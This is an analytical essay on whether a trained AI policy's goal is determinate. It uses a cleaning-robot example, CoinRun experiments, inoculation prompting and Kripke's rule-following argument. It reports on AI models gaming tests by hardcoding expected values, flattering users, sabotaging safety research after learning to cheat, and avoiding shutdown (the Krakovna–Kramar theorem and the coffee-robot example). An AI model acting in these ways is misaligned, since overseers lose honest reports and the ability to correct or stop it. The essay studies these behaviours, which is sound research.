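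Chomsky, Friedman and the philosopher Colin McGinn reject the inference. In *Determinacy of Translation*, McGinn points out that space might be as Einstein described it whenever we run a test and as Newton described it the rest of the time. Our observations don't logically exclude this, but nobody concludes that space is indeterminate between the two. He thinks the case for indeterminacy is even weaker for minds, because speakers also know their own meanings from the inside. That last argument doesn't help with a cleaning robot, which can't report its own goals.

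The opposite mistake is to assume that enough study must reveal a goal. The engineer could learn everything about the robot's circuits and still find nothing that favours one of her two descriptions over the other. Quine's remark about everyday talk applies here even if he was wrong about translation.

### The complete-facts test

Friedman's formulation turns into a test for policies if we replace the complete physical truth with the facts that could bear on a policy's goal. Four kinds of fact go on the list:

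- the weights, since they are the policy's counterpart of a speaker's brain;
- the training record, which the weights don't reveal, because two different records could in principle produce the same weights;
- the environment, because the floor and the sensor are things outside the network;
- every counterfactual response, meaning what the policy would do in each situation, or how probable each action would be.

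The test is whether fixing all of these facts makes "it aims at the signal" true or false. The claim itself can't be one of them, or the test would be trivial, like counting a favourite manual among the facts. We also have to define "aiming", since the facts about a network don't include a definition. If a policy aims at whatever it chooses when it takes outcome and signal to conflict, its responses settle the question. Someone who thinks aiming requires a certain inner representation or history may get a different answer from the same facts. Saul Kripke's argument about rule-following challenges the idea that responses could ever be enough.

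The test can give three verdicts on the claims "it aims at the signal" and "it aims at the outcome".

| Verdict | What the complete facts do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | They make one claim true and the other false, but the available evidence does not show which | A frozen robot that would serve the reading in every conflict, trained in rooms without conflicts |
| No single fact | They do not make one claim true and the other false, and nothing later will | A frozen robot that settles for a clean floor or a zero reading, whichever takes less work |
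| Fact not yet formed | They do not make one claim true and the other false today, but a later event will | A robot that goes on learning in a home where the owner will reward either clean floors or zero readings |

There can be facts about the robot's aims even when the verdict is "no single fact". In the table's example, both claims are false, but it is true that the robot takes the easier way to either result. The verdict would also be "no single fact" if the complete facts settled neither claim, as Quine thinks they do with the two manuals. Only a policy that still changes, through further training or memory, can form a goal later.

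All three verdicts are compatible with the cleaning robot's 1,000 episodes. If the engineer has frozen the weights, she can rule out the verdict that the fact has not formed yet. She can investigate the other two by putting a copy of the robot in a room with a cloth over the sensor. Quine's linguist has no further test to run, because the evidence already includes every possible response.

If the copy stops work under the cloth, that one test rules out eight of the sixteen behaviours, including the one that always serves the floor. Of the eight that remain, one always serves the reading and seven are mixed. She would then know that the robot is not outcome-directed, but not yet whether it has a hidden aim at the signal or no single aim.

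## How much does training settle about behaviour in new situations?

An engineer who puts a copy of her robot in a room with a cloth-covered sensor assumes that the robot already has a response to the cloth, and that her test will reveal it. Training turns a record of episodes into a set of weights, and the record leaves open much about what those weights will be. But once the policy is frozen, its weights determine how it acts in each new situation, apart from chance.

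### From the training record to the weights

A much simpler robot than the one in the training rooms shows why the record leaves the weights open. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the sensor reads dirty and 0 if it reads zero, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the camera shows dirt and 0 if it doesn't. The robot calculates a score,

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 - 1$$

and scrubs if the score is above zero. In training the sensor was always right, so the two inputs were always equal. The robot therefore does everything correctly as long as $w_1 + w_2$ is more than 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and they behave differently once sensor and camera disagree:

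| $w_1$ (sensor) | $w_2$ (camera) | Cloth over the sensor, floor dirty | Dark knot in the wood, floor clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Stops | Scrubs the knot |
| 0 | 2 | Scrubs | Stops |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Scrubs | Scrubs the knot |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Stops | Stops |

More episodes of the same kind can't distinguish between these rows. A policy-gradient update changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the inputs here are equal, so both weights always move by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Suppose one robot starts with a sensor weight of 1 and a camera weight of −1, another starts with −1 and 1, and training adds 1.25 to every weight. The first ends at 2.25 and 0.25 and follows its sensor, while the second ends at 0.25 and 2.25 and follows its camera. Both robots had the same episodes and differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the computer's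 random choices, including the starting weights.

The design of the network also affects which signal the robot learns to follow. If the network receives the camera's dirt signal as 0.1 instead of 1, the camera's weight changes a tenth as fast. The robot also multiplies that weight by 0.1 when it computes the score, so the camera's share of the score grows only a hundredth as fast as the sensor's. A robot that starts with both weights at zero would then learn to follow its sensor.

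The order of the episodes does not affect the gap between the weights in this small model. In a large network it can matter, because each update changes the effect of the next. In reinforcement learning, the policy's early choices also affect which episodes it learns from later.

### From the weights to the behaviour

If the engineer freezes the robot's weights at 0.25 and 2.25, its score under a cloth is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, so it scrubs. She can work this out before anyone hangs up a cloth, and it would be true even if nobody ever did. If the robot instead scrubs with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score, the weights fix that probability at 78 percent whenever it meets a cloth, but not whether it scrubs on a particular occasion.

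The same holds for a large frozen network, although nobody can do the sum by hand and the engineer would have to run the network on the right input. For a language model, the input is all the text in front of it, including earlier turns of the conversation and the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that usually comes from the developer. Two prompts that differ by one word are two inputs, and the weights fix the probabilities of every possible answer to each. (A policy that goes on learning is different, because its response next year depends partly on what happens to it before then.)

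So the frozen robot's behaviour under the cloth can be unknown to everyone and already settled.

### The goals that fit the record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a formal account of what training leaves open. They divide the possible states of the world into $S_{\text{train}}$, the states that the agent visited in training, and $S_{\text{ood}}$, the states it did not visit ("ood" stands for "out of distribution"). A candidate goal is a list r that assigns a reward to every state. Let f(s) be the action the trained agent takes in state s, and let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the total reward it can expect under r if it takes action a there. The *training-compatible goal set* is then

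$$G_T = \{\, r : f(s) \text{ maximises } Q_r(s,a) \text{ over all actions } a, \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}} \,\}$$

In words, a goal belongs to the set if everything the agent did in training was the best thing to do for that goal.

For the cleaning robot, we can describe the end of an episode by the true state of the floor and the reading of the sensor. That gives four combinations, and the robot encountered two of them in training.

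| State at the end | Seen in training? | Goal: clean floor | Goal: zero reading | Goal: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor clean, sensor reads zero | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor dirty, sensor reads dirty | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor dirty, sensor reads zero | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor clean, sensor reads dirty | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three goals are in $G_T$, and so is every other list with a higher number in the first row than in the second. The last two rows can have any numbers, because the robot could not reach those states from the training rooms. If it could have reached a dirty floor with a zero reading, for instance by parking on a doormat, some of these lists would not be in $G_T$.

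The two goals lead to different behaviour in the new rooms. Suppose that working takes 0.1 off the robot's score. With the cloth in place, a robot with the clean-floor goal gets 0.9 for cleaning and 0 for stopping, so it cleans. A robot with the zero-reading goal gets 0.9 for cleaning and 1 for stopping, so it stops. Yet the only difference between the goals is that the numbers in the last two rows are swapped.

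Krakovna and Kramar use swaps like this to prove a theorem about shutdown. An agent finds itself in a new state in which it can either shut down or stay on and keep returning to any one of n other states. They assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent discounts later rewards very little, and that it can't get back to any state it saw in training. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, its reward for shutdown must be larger than its reward for any of the n states, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the others repeatedly. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of the n states makes staying on the better choice, and the new goal still fits the training record because the swap involves only unseen states. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour staying on. If n is 9, at least 90 percent of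 the goals that fit the training record lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

To turn this share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from the set, with every goal equally likely. They list both assumptions as simplifications. Critics of counting arguments reject the second, and experiments give reason to doubt it, because learning can favour the same goal in repeated runs.

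### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the classic experiments, training small networks without memory to play simple video games. In CoinRun, their agents practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The researchers then moved the coin and tested the agents without further training, on inputs that the training record did not cover. The conference version of their paper reports that behaviour in each experiment was consistent across ten random seeds. If training picked at random from the goals that fit the training record, some of those agents should have gone for the coin.

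An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so counting coins can overstate how often it was seeking them. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin that it couldn't see, and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a different baseline. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that cycled randomly between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and obstacles plausibly explains the difference. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

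More varied training changes how agents behave in new situations, though the amount of variety needed differs between games. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels made a large difference. In a maze game where the cheese was originally always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region in which it could appear, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

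Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also found coins in the rest of the level. Its training was equally compatible with the goal "get the coin if it is in the last fifth, otherwise run to the end". The agent learned something more general, although no training level required it.

In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that position was not a clue. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Yellow gems and red lines never occurred in training, so the reward did not favour colour over shape. That preference came from the network and the algorithm. Neither choice is clearly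 wrong until the designers say whether they wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines.

In a third game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

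Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent recorded images from 50 new levels without receiving any reward there. The algorithm compared these with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. The training record could not settle which was intended, so a person chose by picking one of two pictures. After further practice on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without the human choice, got it in 65.42 percent. These are the company's own results on one game.

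### Two stand-in goals in one agent

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which uses an *actor* to choose actions and a *critic* to predict how much reward is still to come. The algorithm makes an action more likely when the result is better than the critic predicted. In these agents, the actor and critic shared most of one network and learned from the same episodes.

To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers gave it 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could walk through. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor that pursued the states the critic rated highest would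 have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor ran on through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to keep going right, but neither had learned to value the coin. Before the wall became permeable, reaching the wall and going right required the same moves. The policy is the actor, since the critic never acts. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted, every time, that the agent would stop at the wall.

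### The same answers under a different instruction

In these games, the training record is easy to describe as a list of levels, moves and points. For language models, it is harder to say what belongs in the record. Two research groups showed this in 2025 with a method that both called *inoculation prompting*. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model to reproduce a given set of answers, and changed only the instructions that came before the answers.

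In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. They trained it again on the same answers, this time putting the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem. When tested without the instruction, this model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

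Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen 2, a small open model, on solutions to programming problems that passed the visible test by writing the expected value into the code. In some training runs, the prompt asked for code that works only on the provided test. When tested without that instruction, the models from these runs wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained on the same code with an ordinary prompt. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, although every example it learned from was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse.

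Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model less when an instruction makes the answer less surprising. In the example of the one-weight robot that could scrub or park, each rewarded scrub raised the weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p was the probability of scrubbing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers an English question in Spanish 1 percent of the time without the instruction and 95 percent of the time with it. The factor 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training pushes the model only weakly towards Spanish. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

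Two findings support this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to suppress it better when used during training. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in the cases where the model followed the instructions. Tan and colleagues taught a model invented associations, such as that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and found that a prompt relying on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

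Small changes in wording can greatly weaken the effect. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the training answers always agreed with the user, who was always right. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct kept it from learning to flatter users, but telling it to "respond" as if the solution was correct worked much less well.

Wichers and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) did, in an experiment described in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. This is a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. When the system prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not become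 misaligned more broadly.

Jose and Stastny obtained the same result with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The inoculated models cheated but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit.

The researchers also tried giving the model permission through training instead of the prompt. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, and the five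 without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The same message had opposite effects depending on whether it appeared in the prompt or in earlier training.

For these models, "the training data" has to include the instructions that came with each answer and whatever the model had learned before. In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, the instruction is part of the state, so a maths problem preceded by "You always speak in Spanish" is a different state from the problem alone. The inoculated model was never trained on the problem alone. Someone who knew only the answers that training reinforced could not predict which of these models would reply in Spanish.

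### What the ordinary test misses

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for the suppressed behaviour in situations that resembled the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Without a system prompt, the model gave few harmful answers to ordinary questions, but it gave more under the training prompt and under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and a model trained on secure code gave no harmful answers under the harmless prompts.

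In another experiment, the researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary answers with 90 that matched facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. Models trained on this data sometimes claimed to be Hitler when asked their name in the format of the 90 answers. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" prevented this in nine of ten runs when the models were tested without a system prompt. When tested with that prompt, the nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the claim back at substantial rates.

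Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90 percent of answers. All were fine-tuned from the same GPT-4.1 on the same data, so the difference came from chance in the fine-tuning, which may include the order of the examples. In CoinRun, ten seeds led to the same behaviour, so one experiment doesn't show how much the seed will matter in another. But each of these models was frozen when the test began, so one that made the claim 90 percent of the time already had that tendency before anyone typed the prompt, and would have seemed cured if nobody had tried it.

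In real reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate this. They had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, trained it on those answers, and compared it with a copy trained on another model's wrong answers. The copy trained on its own answers gave no harmful replies under prompts that were only similar to the training prompt. Under the exact training prompt, it still gave harmful replies about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for the other copy. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so the method does not help reliably.

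Two other papers report similar results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a variant that uses an invented word in the training prompts. A test prompt that mentioned quarantine, which resembled those prompts, raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings the old behaviour back more strongly when the model's internal activity under it is closer to the activity under the training prompt. Similarity of internal activity predicts the effect better than similarity of wording does. If that holds up, researchers could use it to choose which prompts to test first.

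### From behaviour to goal

The training record clearly underdetermines what a frozen policy would do in a new situation. The record is compatible with several answers, but the weights fix a single answer or a single set of probabilities. Even with the weights, an engineer may not think of the input that matters.

The robot's goal may or may not be a hidden fact of the same kind. The simple robot with weights of 1.5 and 1.5 scrubs whenever the sensor or the camera indicates dirt, so we know everything it will ever do. Three people could agree about all of its movements and still describe it differently. One may say that it wants a clean floor and a zero reading, another that it wants to remove any sign of dirt, and a third that it only adds up two numbers.

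The CoinRun agent raises the same difficulty. It ran through the wall, so it was not trying to reach the wall. But "move right" and "get as far right as possible" lead to the same moves on a level where nothing blocks the way. Krakovna and Kramar infer goals from behaviour by assuming that the agent has learned a reward function, and none of these experiments tests that assumption.

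## Would knowing everything a policy would do reveal its goal?

Suppose the engineer had a list of what her frozen robot would do in every possible room, including rooms that nobody will ever build. On the simplest account of goals, she could use the list to work out what the robot aims at, because aiming at the signal or the outcome just means choosing it whenever the policy takes the two to conflict. Philosophers call this kind of account *dispositional* because it defines a goal by what the policy would do, even in situations that never arise.

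### What a definition of a goal is for

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed that a definition of an AI system's "objective" should be both probable and predictive. A definition is probable if trained systems are likely to have an objective in that sense, and predictive if knowing the objective helps us predict what a system will do in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar adopt both terms in their argument about shutdown.

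The dispositional account has trouble with both requirements. The engineer can call her robot signal-directed only if she already knows what it would do in every conflict, so she can't use that label to predict that it will stop under a cloth. In practice she would watch a few conflicts and guess the rest, and her guess is only as good as her reasons for thinking that the robot treats all conflicts alike. The account provides no such reasons, and it doesn't imply that training is likely to produce consistent robots.

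Looser definitions are no better. If a policy's goal is any reward function that its behaviour maximises in every situation, then every policy has a goal, because we can always write down a function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else. This goal predicts nothing, since we must already know everything the policy does to write it down. If the goal only has to fit the behaviour in training, then the clean floor and the zero reading are both in the training-compatible goal set, even though they imply different behaviour in the case of the cloth.

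### Guaranteeing the result

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that requires much less than the full list of what a policy would do. An agent intends to cause a result with an action if some other action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to have the same result. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. So he intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

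To apply this test to an AI system, an observer guarantees the result and checks whether the behaviour changes. In one demonstration, a user told OpenAI's GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended him to seek medical help. In another, researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

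The engineer can guarantee the cleaning robot's reading by putting a cloth over the sensor. A robot that follows its sensor then stops, so it had intended the reading. A robot that follows its camera keeps scrubbing, so for it the reading was a side effect, like the car. The engineer could also guarantee a clean floor by sending in a human cleaner first. With a working sensor, both robots then stay in the dock, so both had intended a clean floor, the sensor robot as a means to the reading. Ward and colleagues want the test to include means, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to run the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. The engineer therefore learns more by guaranteeing the reading than by guaranteeing the floor, because the two robots respond differently only when the reading is guaranteed.

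The cloth test alone does not distinguish all the robots that differ. The robot from the previous section with weights of 0.8 and 0.8 scrubs only if both its sensor and its camera indicate dirt. It stops in the cloth test, as does the robot that follows only its sensor. But when a dark knot in a clean floor makes the sensor read dirty, the first robot stops and the sensor-only robot scrubs the knot.

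Ward and colleagues also apply the test to the CoinRun agents from earlier experiments. When a coin directly in front of the standard agent guarantees that it will get the coin, it still runs to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many places does change its route, so it had intended to get the coin. A complete test would also check every combination of results that includes the coin, because an agent may act for several reasons at once. For example, Alice might give to charity only because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes all at once. Ward and colleagues admit that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

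A change in behaviour provably reveals an agent's real reasons if two conditions hold. The agent must choose the best available policy after every possible intervention, and it must change its policy only when the new one is strictly better. Trained policies don't reliably meet these conditions. A robot might stop under a cloth because the pattern on the cloth disrupts its network, and a test based on changes in behaviour would wrongly imply that the robot had intended a zero reading.

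### A broken sensor that the robot trusts

A robot that wants a clean floor and trusts a broken sensor behaves like a robot that wants a low reading. Both stop when a cloth covers the sensor. The dispositional account allows for this because it applies only to cases in which the policy believes the signal and the outcome conflict. The engineer therefore has to know the robot's beliefs before she can infer its goal, and she has to infer both from its behaviour.

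Strong desires can make up for weak beliefs. Under the cloth, the sensor reads zero and the camera shows dirt. Suppose the robot thinks the floor is dirty with probability q, a clean floor is worth V to it, and scrubbing costs c. It scrubs if

$$qV > c$$

A robot that gives dirt a probability of 0.5 and values a clean floor at 1 has a product of 0.5. So does a robot that gives dirt a probability of only 0.05 and values a clean floor at 10. These two robots make the same choice under the cloth however much or little scrubbing costs. The exchange works for any number of possible states s. If P(s) is the probability of a state and U(a, s) is the value of taking action a in it, then

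$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s) = \sum_s \frac{P(s)}{k_s}\cdot k_s\,U(a,s)$$

for any positive numbers $k_s$. We can divide each probability by its k, multiply each value by the same k, and rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every action keeps its rank.

The engineer could offer the robot a bet on whether the floor is dirty, with extra battery charge as the prize. The robot with q = 0.5 would accept odds that the robot with q = 0.05 would refuse. This works only if the robot values charge equally in dirty and clean rooms, and a robot that needs charge for scrubbing may value it more in a dirty room. So the engineer can infer the robot's belief from the bet only by assuming something about its desires.

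She could also change only the robot's belief, for example by letting it watch her hang the cloth over the sensor. A robot that wants a clean floor and can learn from what it sees should then distrust the sensor and scrub, while a robot that wants a zero reading should still stop. The complete list also includes what the robot would do after watching her. So an engineer who tests one room with a broken sensor can't tell the two robots apart, but an engineer with the complete list often can.

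She can't do this with every robot. The robot with a sensor weight of 2 and a camera weight of 0 has no memory and ignores its camera, so no evidence will ever change how it treats its sensor. "It wants a zero reading" and "it wants a clean floor and trusts its sensor unconditionally" predict the same movements in every possible room. The sensor is also the robot's only source of information about both the floor and the reading, so it never takes the two to conflict. Read literally, the dispositional account counts this robot as both outcome-directed and signal-directed, because it never recognises a conflict and so never fails to choose either one. It makes more sense to say that the account doesn't classify this robot as either.

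Language models do respond to evidence, but their beliefs can still be hard to separate from their goals. In a third demonstration by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the added sentence changed a belief. Or it may have known all along and weighed helpfulness against harm differently once the word appeared. The first explanation would become less likely if GPT-4, when shown only the French text, readily identified it as a recipe for an explosive.

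### Fourteen robots that fit neither goal

Even if the engineer knows what the robot believes, 14 of the 16 behaviours in the four divergence cases are mixed, and on this account all 14 are neither outcome-directed nor signal-directed. That is correct, but it groups together very different robots. One favours the floor in three cases and the reading in the fourth, while another always pursues whichever is easier.

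We could count a robot as signal-directed if it chooses the signal nearly every time, rather than every time. Turner's 2025 forecast does something like this with a threshold of 70 percent. But the percentage depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs. Suppose a robot puts the floor first by day and the reading first by night. If nine in ten of the conflicts an engineer observes occur by day, she will find the robot 90 percent outcome-directed, while a colleague on the night shift may find it 90 percent signal-directed. The robot's behaviour doesn't determine which mix of conflicts we should use to measure its goal.

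We could also give up the two labels and keep the list, which is enough for many purposes. An owner who runs the robot only by day can rely on it. But she can't learn from the list whether the robot wants something different at night. Perhaps it relies on the sensor then only because its camera can't see in the dark. In that case it would be making mistakes that a better camera would fix. If it instead pursued the reading at night, a better camera would change nothing. To call something a mistake, we need a standard that the behaviour can fall short of, and philosophers have long doubted that behaviour can supply one.

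### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised this doubt in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should answer 5 if she wants to use the word as before. All her past sums fit both functions. The sceptic lets her inspect every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, and asks her to name the one that makes it true that she meant plus.

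A natural answer is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke has two objections that matter for robots.

The first is that dispositions are finite. Nobody can add numbers so long that reading them out would take more than a lifetime. If we redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for such numbers, her dispositions fit both functions equally well. A frozen robot with a digital camera and no memory has a finite number of possible inputs, so its list of responses is finite too. But the goal of a clean floor also applies to floors too large for the robot to clean. Suppose the robot can clean up to 200 square metres on a full battery, and a floor counts as *quean* if all of it is clean or at least 200 square metres of it are. Then a robot that wants clean floors and a robot that wants quean floors do the same thing in every room.

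The second objection is that dispositions include errors. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he means a strange function for which 28 is the right answer, and he never makes a mistake. Now suppose a robot scrubs under every cloth except red ones. On the simple dispositional account, the robot must want something other than a clean floor, so skipping the red cloths can't be a mistake.

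Several philosophers reply that the relevant dispositions are the ones a person would show under better conditions. Simon Blackburn compares them to the fragility of a glass, which would break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though no ordinary glass could survive the trip. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would still be the same kind of thing there, whereas a person would need a brain as large as the universe to add extremely large numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude that she has the ability to become world champion.

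Whether idealized conditions can distinguish clean from quean depends on what limits the robot. If the limit is the battery, they can, because the battery is not part of the policy. The engineer can fit a larger one without touching the weights, and in a hall of 300 square metres, a robot that cleans will then finish the floor while one that queans will stop at 200. If the limit lies in the network itself, for example because it is too small to keep track of a large hall, a larger network would be a different policy, and Boghossian's objection applies.

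Many language models have limits of the second kind. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, treating the training data as the past sums. In its addition tests, every model was close to perfect on numbers of the lengths it had trained on, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The paper answers the reply that a model has a disposition covering new cases by asking how anyone knows that the disposition is for plus and not for quus. This is a good question about evidence, but a frozen model's responses to longer sums do not depend on what anyone knows. Those responses leave open whether the model was adding and broke down, or was following some other rule correctly.

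Jared Warren answers the error problem by appealing to normal conditions, in which nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with Jones's thinking. On his account, Jones means addition if, in normal conditions, she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases and the share of other answers shrinks towards zero as she does more sums. The encyclopedia entry objects that Jones could fit this description and still mean a quus-like function that she keeps getting wrong. To rule that out, it seems, Warren would have to add that she means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

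The same problem arises for the robot. An engineer can exclude flat batteries, stalled motors and random glitches from normal conditions without deciding what the robot wants. If the robot stops under the cloth in 3 percent of runs because a motor overheats, cooling the motor will fix the problem, and everyone can agree that it was a failure. But she can't decide whether a covered sensor is a normal condition in the same way. Someone who thinks the robot wants a clean floor will count the cloth as interference, while someone who thinks it wants a zero reading will see nothing abnormal about the cloth, so they would have to agree on the goal before they could agree on the conditions.

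### Many goals for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn the problem of mistakes into mathematics. They write about *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for working out from someone's behaviour which rewards they pursue. Most of these methods assume that people act rationally, apart from random slips. Real people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer two things at once. One is the reward function R. The other is the *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if

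$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, like the engineer with her complete list, so more observation can't teach the observer anything. They then show that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always define a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function. The behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

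They single out three *degenerate* pairs that anyone can construct from the policy. For a robot that scrubs a dirty floor with a cloth over its sensor, $R_\pi$ is the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to anything else.

| Planner | Reward function | Reward for scrubbing | Reward for stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | $R_\pi$ | 1 | 0 | Scrubs |
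| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | $-R_\pi$ | −1 | 0 | Scrubs |
| Indifferent: does what this robot does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | 0 | 0 | Scrubs |

The first description makes the robot perfectly successful, the second makes it fail at every step, and the third gives it no preferences. All three match its behaviour in every room, since we can repeat the calculation for each room.

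The minus-sign trick also works on sensible descriptions. In the earlier example, a robot that wants a clean floor valued cleaning under the cloth at 0.9 and stopping at 0, so it cleaned. A robot that wants a dirty floor values them at −0.9 and 0. If it always takes the option it considers worst, it cleans too.

The broken sensor is a less extreme example of the same result. If a robot stops under the cloth, we can explain this with the goal of a zero reading and a competent planner, or with the goal of a clean floor and a planner that relies too much on the sensor.

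### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They show in two steps that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any pair can be.

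First, suppose that we have a program that writes out a sensible pair, n bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a slightly longer program can write out the policy. Second, each degenerate pair follows from the policy by a short recipe, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does". Adding this recipe makes the program a little longer again. If c is the combined length of the additions, then

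$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le n + c$$

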